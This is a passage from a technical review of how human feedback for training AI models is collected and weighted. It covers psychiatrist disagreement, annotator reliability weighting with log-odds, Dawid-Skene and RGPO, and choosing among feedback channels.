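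The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087, for how clearly an answer set out the AI's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.80 on the least reliable scale would take 42 psychiatrists.

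Disagreement was greatest on some of the most dangerous subjects. Ratings differed from their average by 0.60 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The paper's abstract ranks suicide and self-harm as the most disputed subjects, although answers that might reinforce hallucinations were slightly more disputed than either. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

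Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists had different clinical outlooks and were not simply careless. On the scale for the AI's limits, psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. In interviews afterwards, C reported giving high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A looked first for direct harm, B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and C emphasised cultural context.

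This is good evidence that A and C used different standards on that scale. Some of the other evidence is weaker. The researchers point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A scored 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all the answers, so A's score made almost no difference to C's.

The paper also describes the two harm scales inconsistently. In one passage 5 is the best score on every scale, but in another a higher harm score means more harm. C gave the highest harm scores, averaging more than 4.7. The researchers take this to mean that C was strict throughout, but if 5 was the best score, C judged the answers safer than the other raters did. Averages this close to the maximum also leave little room for scores to differ between answers, which lowers the ICC however carefully people rate.

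No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so the study can't distinguish stable opinions from random variation. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have worked out some of their reasons in hindsight.

Three people are enough to show that qualified experts can disagree this much despite a shared rubric, and the researchers call their result an "existence proof". But a sample of three is too small to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, and one unusual rater affects two of the three pairs. The study also had no lay raters, so it can't show whether psychiatrists agree with each other more or less than other people would.

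The researchers doubt that more discussion would help, because agreement would require one psychiatrist to abandon a professional conviction. But a more specific rubric might settle part of the dispute. A and C would probably agree on whether an answer says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. They would still disagree about which of these a chatbot must do, but the developer could decide that openly instead of averaging scores of 2 and 4.

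### Other specialists who grade AI work

The psychiatrists' results are unusually poor. GDPval's expert graders agreed almost as often as the professional translators did, though an average over 44 occupations can hide large differences between professions. Neither the graders nor the translators clearly agreed more often than InstructGPT's contractors.

Simple, well-defined categories may help raters agree even about suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians and an AI judge sorted chatbot behaviour into categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm". In 8.4% of 1,350 comparisons, one rated the potential for harm as high and the other rated it as low or absent. This measures agreement between clinicians and the AI, not among clinicians, but clinicians who disagreed widely about which responses were dangerous could not all have matched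 the same AI so well.

### Training and discussion

Training doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students spent a semester learning to classify evaluative language, such as praise for a person or an object. They worked from written guidelines, did regular homework and practised in pairs, but did not reach high agreement on sentences from TED talks. The categories overlap, and none of the students was a native English speaker. The standard was a single senior linguist's labels, which can't show whether experts would have agreed with each other.

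Shorter training may work for simpler questions. One of the four sets in the empathy study used crowdworkers with an hour's training. Kumar and colleagues stress that they did worse than the experts at judging whether a response explored the person's experiences (a kappa of 0.51, against a median of 0.76 between experts). But on the other two questions in the set, they matched the experts' median rating better than the experts typically matched one another (0.70 against 0.53, and 0.37 against 0.29). The median is an easier target than another expert's rating, but these crowdworkers were clearly not far behind.

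Discussion raises agreement more directly. For the image-editing test in *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), pairs of experts in generative AI discussed five edited versions of a picture until they agreed on a ranking. In a controlled comparison with independent labelling, discussion raised the rate of full agreement by 12.12% (it is unclear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase) when annotators judged whether an edit had left the rest of the picture unchanged. A pair's rankings were more than 97% consistent with the majority vote of all the experts.

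Discussion between experts should improve their labels, since one may point out a flaw that the other missed. But agreement reached through discussion is much weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement reached independently. Suppose two annotators choose between two options, and each is right 80% of the time. If they work independently, they are right about 94% of the time when they agree. If one always defers to the other, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time.

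For *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), at least two experts marked errors in each of 60 translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. They then met and settled every difference, reaching "100% consensus". That figure is a result of the procedure and doesn't measure how reliable the experts were. Having a second team repeat the process separately and comparing the two teams' results would be more informative.

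Experts can also build on earlier work without meeting. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), expert translators revised error marks that they or other translators had made, which improved the quality of the ratings. The final marks are again not independent, because the reviser starts from the earlier marks and may be reluctant to change them, as editors often are.

Labels that experts have agreed on can still be valuable for training. *Beyond Prompts* gave an AI model examples of marked errors before asking it to find errors itself. The model scored 39.3 out of 100 with no examples, 37.0 with examples from WMT's annotators and 38.8 with examples from single professionals. Its score improved consistently only with examples that several professionals had reconciled. The test scored the model against professionals' marks, so part of the benefit may have come from learning their conventions.

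A developer can ask experts to label each item alone, record those labels, and only then let the experts discuss their differences. The first labels show how reliable the experts are, and the discussion can produce better final labels.

### Gaps in the evidence on edits and demonstrations

Most direct contrasts between experts and other people concern scores and error marks, and there is less evidence about comparisons. Even *Beyond Prompts* used error scores to determine which translation was preferred, instead of having annotators choose directly.

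Studies of edits usually involve only experts. In the LAMP study, professional writers improved AI prose, but no untrained group edited the same paragraphs. In *neuralCAD-Edit*, Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy (2026) asked ten designers with at least eight years' experience to modify three-dimensional models of objects. When one designer carried out another's request, panels of five experts judged the result acceptable 78% of the time, compared with 25% for the best AI model. Because all the designers were experienced, the study doesn't show how much of their success came from experience.

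For demonstrations, the clearest contrast is between better and worse robot operators, who differ more in their practice at controlling a robot than in professional knowledge. To find out what expertise adds to written demonstrations or edits, researchers would need to give experts and non-experts the same tasks and equal time, then have others judge the results without knowing who produced them.

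## Weighting labels and channels by their reliability

Most developers count every annotator's vote equally. This wastes information if some annotators are more accurate than others. Weighting every channel equally also wastes information when, for example, people's comparisons are more reliable than their demonstrations.

### When one vote should beat three

Suppose several annotators choose between answers A and B, and nothing suggests in advance which is better. If an annotator who is right with probability p votes for A, that vote is p/(1 − p) times as likely if A really is better as it is if B is better. When annotators make independent errors, Bayes' rule tells the developer to multiply these ratios together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should count by

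weight = log(p / (1 − p))

A rater who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

An annotator with an accuracy of 0.84 has a weight of 1.66. One with an accuracy of 0.60 has a weight of 0.41, and three of them together have 1.22. If the first annotator prefers A and the other three prefer B, the developer should therefore choose A. It would take five of the weaker annotators to outvote the stronger one. With these weights, the group of four is right 84% of the time, compared with 73% if every vote counts equally and a coin toss settles ties.

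The three weaker annotators still affect how confident the developer should be. The chance that A is better is 95% if all four annotators prefer it, but only 61% if just the strongest one does. The developer can train on these probabilities instead of just the winner.

The weights depend on accuracies that the developer has to estimate. If the first annotator's true accuracy were below 77%, the other three should outvote that annotator. A test of 20 questions with known answers has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so distinguishing 84% from 77% would take a longer test, of about 110 questions.

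For ratings, the equivalent rule is to correct each score for the annotator's harshness, then weight it by one over its error variance. A score from an annotator who is typically off by half a point then counts four times as much as a score from one who is typically off by a full point.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate annotators' accuracy from their votes alone. The method starts with a guess at the right labels, such as the majority vote, and scores each annotator against that guess. It then weights the votes by these scores to estimate how probable each label is. The new probabilities give new scores, and the cycle repeats until the estimates stop changing.

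The three raters in the earlier example agreed pairwise on 80%, 74% and 68% of items. Measured against the majority vote, their accuracies are 93%, 87% and 81%. The second and third raters outvote the first on 7% of items. After the first round of reweighting, the method estimates a 32% chance that the first rater is right on those items. If all errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, further rounds bring the estimated accuracies to the 95%, 84% and 77% calculated earlier, and that chance rises to 52%.

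The full method uses a table of probabilities for each annotator instead of a single accuracy. The table records, for each correct label, how often the annotator chooses each possible label, so it can represent someone who calls too many ties. Each cycle fits the votes at least as well as the last, but the method can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Like the agreement formula for two raters, it also relies on most annotators doing better than chance.

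### Reliability-guided preference optimisation

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene method to chatbot training. Its method, reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), first estimates whether each pair of answers has a winner or is a tie, and drops the ties. It then weights each remaining pair in training based on how strongly the annotators agree, with reliable annotators counting for more.

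The researchers tested the two parts separately on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with direct preference optimization. The table shows how often the model's answers beat those of older GPT-4 models on two tests scored by AI judges.

| How the researchers used the votes | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
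|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal votes, without the least confident labels | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene labels only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both parts of RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the new labels. Agreement weights helped a little when combined with the new labels, but not on their own. The Dawid-Skene step also classed 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, so some of the benefit may come from discarding doubtful pairs. On Arena-Hard, removing the labels that annotators were least sure about did almost as well as using the new labels.

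The formula for the agreement weights gives an evenly split pair at least half the weight of a unanimous one. When the researchers instead used the raw agreement score, which gives an evenly split pair no weight, the results were no better than with equal votes.

Across two datasets, two models, three training methods and three measures, RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores and lowered four. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with a training method called SimPO. Some of the largest gains only offset losses caused by training. On the second dataset, HelpSteer2, SimPO cut the Llama model's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% before training to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back only to 26.1%.

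The HelpSteer2 results are also harder to interpret because the public data doesn't identify the annotators. Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label for an item as one annotator, everyone who gave the second label as another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these stand-ins and took this as a sign that the approach captures something useful. But HelpSteer2 collected fourth and fifth labels only for disputed items, so the scoring patterns of the fourth and fifth stand-ins may differ more because of the items than because of the people.

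Even with real identities, annotators who had labelled only a few pairs got very low reliability scores that could not be trusted. The researchers tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to larger ones.

### One model for every channel

Log-odds weights apply to votes. To combine votes with edits and demonstrations, a developer needs a model that covers them all. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating all feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options:

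P(choice) = exp(β × value of the choice) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The rationality coefficient, β, sets how strongly the choice depends on value. If β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows, they almost always pick the best option. The channels differ in what the person could have chosen:

| Feedback | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outputs shown |
| Demonstration | Every output the person could have produced |
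| Correction | Every change the person could have made |
| Improved version | The improved version and the original |
| Approval or disapproval | What the system did and what the person expected it to do |

For comparisons, this is the Bradley-Terry model with β added. When two answers are g points apart, an annotator's log-odds weight, log(p/(1 − p)), equals β × g. On the same pairs, the annotator with an accuracy of 0.84 therefore has a β about four times as high as one with an accuracy of 0.60.

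The set of options the person is assumed to have chosen from matters as much as β. If the developer assumes that the editor of the nosebleed answer chose from every possible change, the editor will seem to have approved of the second mistake by leaving it in. The developer can avoid this by treating the edit only as a comparison with the original. Jeon and colleagues warn that developers can get the options wrong when the person never sees them listed.

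Using one β for everybody distorts the values a model learns. Suppose answer A is one point better than B. Careful annotators with a β of 2 will choose A 88% of the time, and careless ones with a β of 0.5 will choose it 62% of the time. A developer who assumes β is 1 for both groups will infer a gap of 2 points from the careful group's votes and half a point from the careless group's. With the right β for each group, the developer will infer a gap of one point from either set of votes.

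However, as in the robot study by Merker and colleagues, choices alone reveal only a product, in this case β times the gap. Estimating β therefore requires some items whose values are already known.

### Fitting beta, and why guessing low is safer

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) estimates β by giving people a known goal. In the paper's simulations, an agent crosses a grid of coloured squares, and each colour is worth a certain number of points. The researchers tell a simulated person what the colours are worth, collect feedback, and find the β that best explains it. They then use this β to infer an unknown goal from new feedback.

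They used 20 pieces of feedback to fit β and five more to learn each new goal. When the simulated people were very noisy, fitting β worked much better than assuming it was 1, and almost as well as knowing its true value. The results were similar for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. If someone chooses an option that is one point worse than the alternative, that choice has a probability of 27% under the true goal when β is 1, but only 0.7% when β is 5. A developer who assumes the higher value treats such a mistake as strong evidence for the wrong goal. If people make no mistakes, the true goal fits their choices at least as well as any other goal, whatever β the developer assumes. A low β then only makes the developer less certain.

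The difference matters when channels conflict. Suppose a developer is deciding between two goals that rank the two options in every choice in opposite orders, always with a one-point gap. Four comparisons, each with a β of 1, support the first goal. One clumsy demonstration, treated as a choice between two routes, has a β of 0.5 and supports the second.

| Assumed β for the demonstration | Probability of the first goal |
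|---|---|
| 0.1 (too low) | 98% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 97% |
| 5 (too high) | 27% |

Underestimating β causes problems too. In the simulations, it led to similar behaviour but less accurate estimates of what each colour was worth. Another problem arose when a program used β to decide which kind of feedback to request. In one test, comparisons had a β of 10 and demonstrations 0.1, but the program assumed 1 for both, so it undervalued comparisons and learned less.

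Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study in which seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five goals. Fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the program could choose between comparisons and demonstrations. The researchers had deliberately made demonstrations harder by giving people slippery controls, so the study doesn't show that demonstrations are usually the noisier channel. It does support fitting β when one channel is much noisier than another.

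### Which channel is most informative?

Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrations and comparisons, using the same β for both channels. Demonstrations were more informative only when people were fairly reliable, even though a person picks a demonstration from many more options. At low values of β, a well-chosen comparison was more informative.

Most possible demonstrations reveal little about the goal, and a noisy demonstrator often gives one of these, such as a route that would score about the same under many different goals. With a comparison, the developer can choose two options that clearly separate the likely goals. The advantage of comparisons therefore depends on choosing those options well.

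Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about comparisons under the opposite assumption, that people make no mistakes. They prove that with unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out more wrong goals than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. Comparisons can rank any two behaviours, including two bad ones, while perfect demonstrations show only that the best behaviour beats the alternatives from the same starting point.

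Demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most when each channel had only five pieces of feedback, because each demonstration implies that the chosen behaviour is at least as good as many others.

| Quality and amount of feedback | Most informative channel | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, unlimited | Comparisons | Proof by Larian and colleagues |
| Perfect, five pieces per channel | Demonstrations | Simulation by Larian and colleagues |
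| Reliable, one piece | Demonstrations | Simulation by Ghosal and colleagues |
| Very noisy, one piece | Comparisons | Simulation by Ghosal and colleagues |

These results are consistent with each other, but they all come from simple worlds in which the goal is a weighted sum of a few features. They are also measured per piece of feedback rather than per hour of work. A comparison that reveals half as much as a demonstration is still the better choice if it takes a tenth of the time.

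Comparisons can also lose their advantage when they are badly chosen. In one test by Larian and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal without touching lava. When the researchers picked questions at random, the agent learned more from emergency stops than from comparisons, because few random pairs of routes differed in their contact with lava.

### Six channels under simulated noise

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* covers more channels and more complex tasks. The researchers tested ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving. One kind of description scores a group of similar situations, and the other compares two such groups. The researchers generated all six kinds of feedback without human participants, using the true scores and expert AI agents, and then added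 noise.

In the two walking tasks reported in most detail, noise hurt ratings and comparisons more than descriptions. Noise did less harm to the reward models trained on demonstrations, but they had matched the true scores less closely to begin with. A closer match didn't reliably produce a better agent. In one task, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that matched the true scores poorly.

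The ranking of channels may not hold for people. The researchers added random errors to scores in some channels and to movements in others, and there is no obvious way to equate the two kinds of noise. The descriptions were also based on scores averaged over many similar situations, which few people could supply. The researchers call for studies with people to find realistic noise levels.

The researchers combined all six channels by averaging the reward models' predictions, and also tried giving more weight to models that were more certain. The combination matched the best single channel in one walking task but did no better than the average channel in another. A model's certainty may be a poor guide to its accuracy, in which case weighting by certainty won't favour the right channel.

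### Training on ratings and comparisons together

The evidence for combining channels is better when both come from people. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated two chatbot answers and then compared them. The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the ratings, the comparisons or both, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs with known winners.

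| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then comparisons ignoring strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Weighting by strength counts a "much better" pair three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Adding comparisons to ratings helped only with these weights. The score rose to 94.1 when the model was then pushed further in the direction the comparisons had moved it.

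The preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the differences in helpfulness scores. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so the comparisons added information where the ratings were too coarse to separate the answers.

The gain from 93.0 to 93.7 is small, and sampling error on a test of this size is at least half a point. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report. The combined model learned from both sets of labels, so the result doesn't show whether collecting comparisons was better than collecting more ratings. Wang and colleagues also removed outlying labels and doubtful pairs before training, which raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, so weights may matter more in uncleaned data.

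### Objections to reliability weights

Weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy can make a shared bias worse. Suppose eight of ten annotators always choose the longer answer, which is better in 70% of pairs, while the other two always choose the better answer. The majority always picks the longer answer, so scoring against the majority gives the eight biased annotators 100% accuracy and the two good ones 70%, the reverse of their true accuracies. The Dawid-Skene method will keep these scores because they fit the votes.

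Questions with known answers can expose this bias if some correct answers are short. Fitting β to known goals is less dependable. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it helped when people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. An optimist's demonstrations are wrong in a consistent direction, but lowering β treats the errors as random.

Weighting by agreement can also suppress minority preferences. Suppose 70% of annotators want brief instructions for treating a nosebleed and 30% want more detail. If this split recurs on similar questions, annotators in the minority will look wrong most of the time. An annotator who agrees with the inferred label on only 30% of pairs gets a weight of −0.85, so their vote for detail counts as evidence for brevity, which is worse than leaving the vote out.

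Huang and colleagues reply that their inferred preference is a statistical summary and not meant to impose a single correct answer. But the training method still receives one winner for each pair, so the model learns to give brief instructions. It would be better to weight raters by how consistently they repeat their own choices and how accurately they answer factual test questions, rather than by their agreement with the group. Someone who wants more detail can do well on both measures and get full weight. If the groups differ, the developer can train separate models or ask users what they want.

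A single weight per person also ignores differences between items. An annotator who is right on 95% of easy pairs and 73% of hard ones has an average accuracy of 84%, which gives a single weight of 1.66. The correct weight is 2.94 for the easy pairs and 0.99 for the hard ones. On a hard pair, three annotators who are each right 60% of the time should therefore outvote this person, but they would not if the single weight were used.

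Huang and colleagues say that their reliability scores allow for difficulty, so annotators who label many ambiguous pairs aren't scored lower for it. This claim seems too strong, because their model describes how each annotator responds to each true label but has no term for how hard a pair is. An annotator who receives harder pairs can therefore look less reliable. Assigning pairs at random reduces the problem, and a developer with enough data can also estimate accuracy separately for each subject.

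### A weighting procedure

The evidence supports parts of the following procedure, but none of these studies tested all of it together.

1. Repeat a small share of each annotator's items, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, and reverse the order of the answers in comparisons. They did not test whether weighting labels by the repeat rate improves a trained model.

2. Mix in calibration tasks with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using a few dozen to a hundred questions that have clear answers and look like ordinary items. They find candidates by choosing the pairs on which a reward model is most certain, and suggest that experts check them. The check matters because a reward model with a bias towards length will be certain about the wrong pairs. In a test with 90 paid annotators, passing these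 questions was a better sign of good work elsewhere than obeying instructions such as "Please select the first option". Clear questions mainly catch careless people, so a developer also needs some hard ones to measure skill.

3. Fit β separately for each channel, using tasks in which people pursue a stated goal, and choose a lower value if the estimate is uncertain. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in simulations and with seven people, but not with text. For a chatbot, the stated goal could be a detailed rubric, although this would measure how well annotators apply the rubric and not how well they report their own preferences.

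4. Compare the channels and annotators by cost. It takes about 25 independent votes from people who are right 60% of the time to match one vote from someone who is right 84% of the time. If the weaker votes cost 20 cents each, the stronger one is worth up to about $5. For ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula supports a similar calculation. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, automated the choice of channel using what each had taught the robot, its cost and the chance that the person would respond. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in four simulated tasks, but it assumed that all feedback was accurate.

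5. Combine the votes using the estimated accuracies, then give each item a weight based on agreement or stated strength. Both kinds of item weight have improved models trained on human labels, though only modestly in most cases. The results for RGPO suggest keeping some weight on disputed items. If the disagreement reflects different tastes, the developer should record both preferences instead of lowering the weight.

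6. Train a second model with equal weights and compare the two using evidence that played no part in setting the weights, such as fact-checks by experts. Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison, but with AI judges. If the weighted model does no better, the developer should keep equal weights, which are simpler and can't turn anyone's vote against them.
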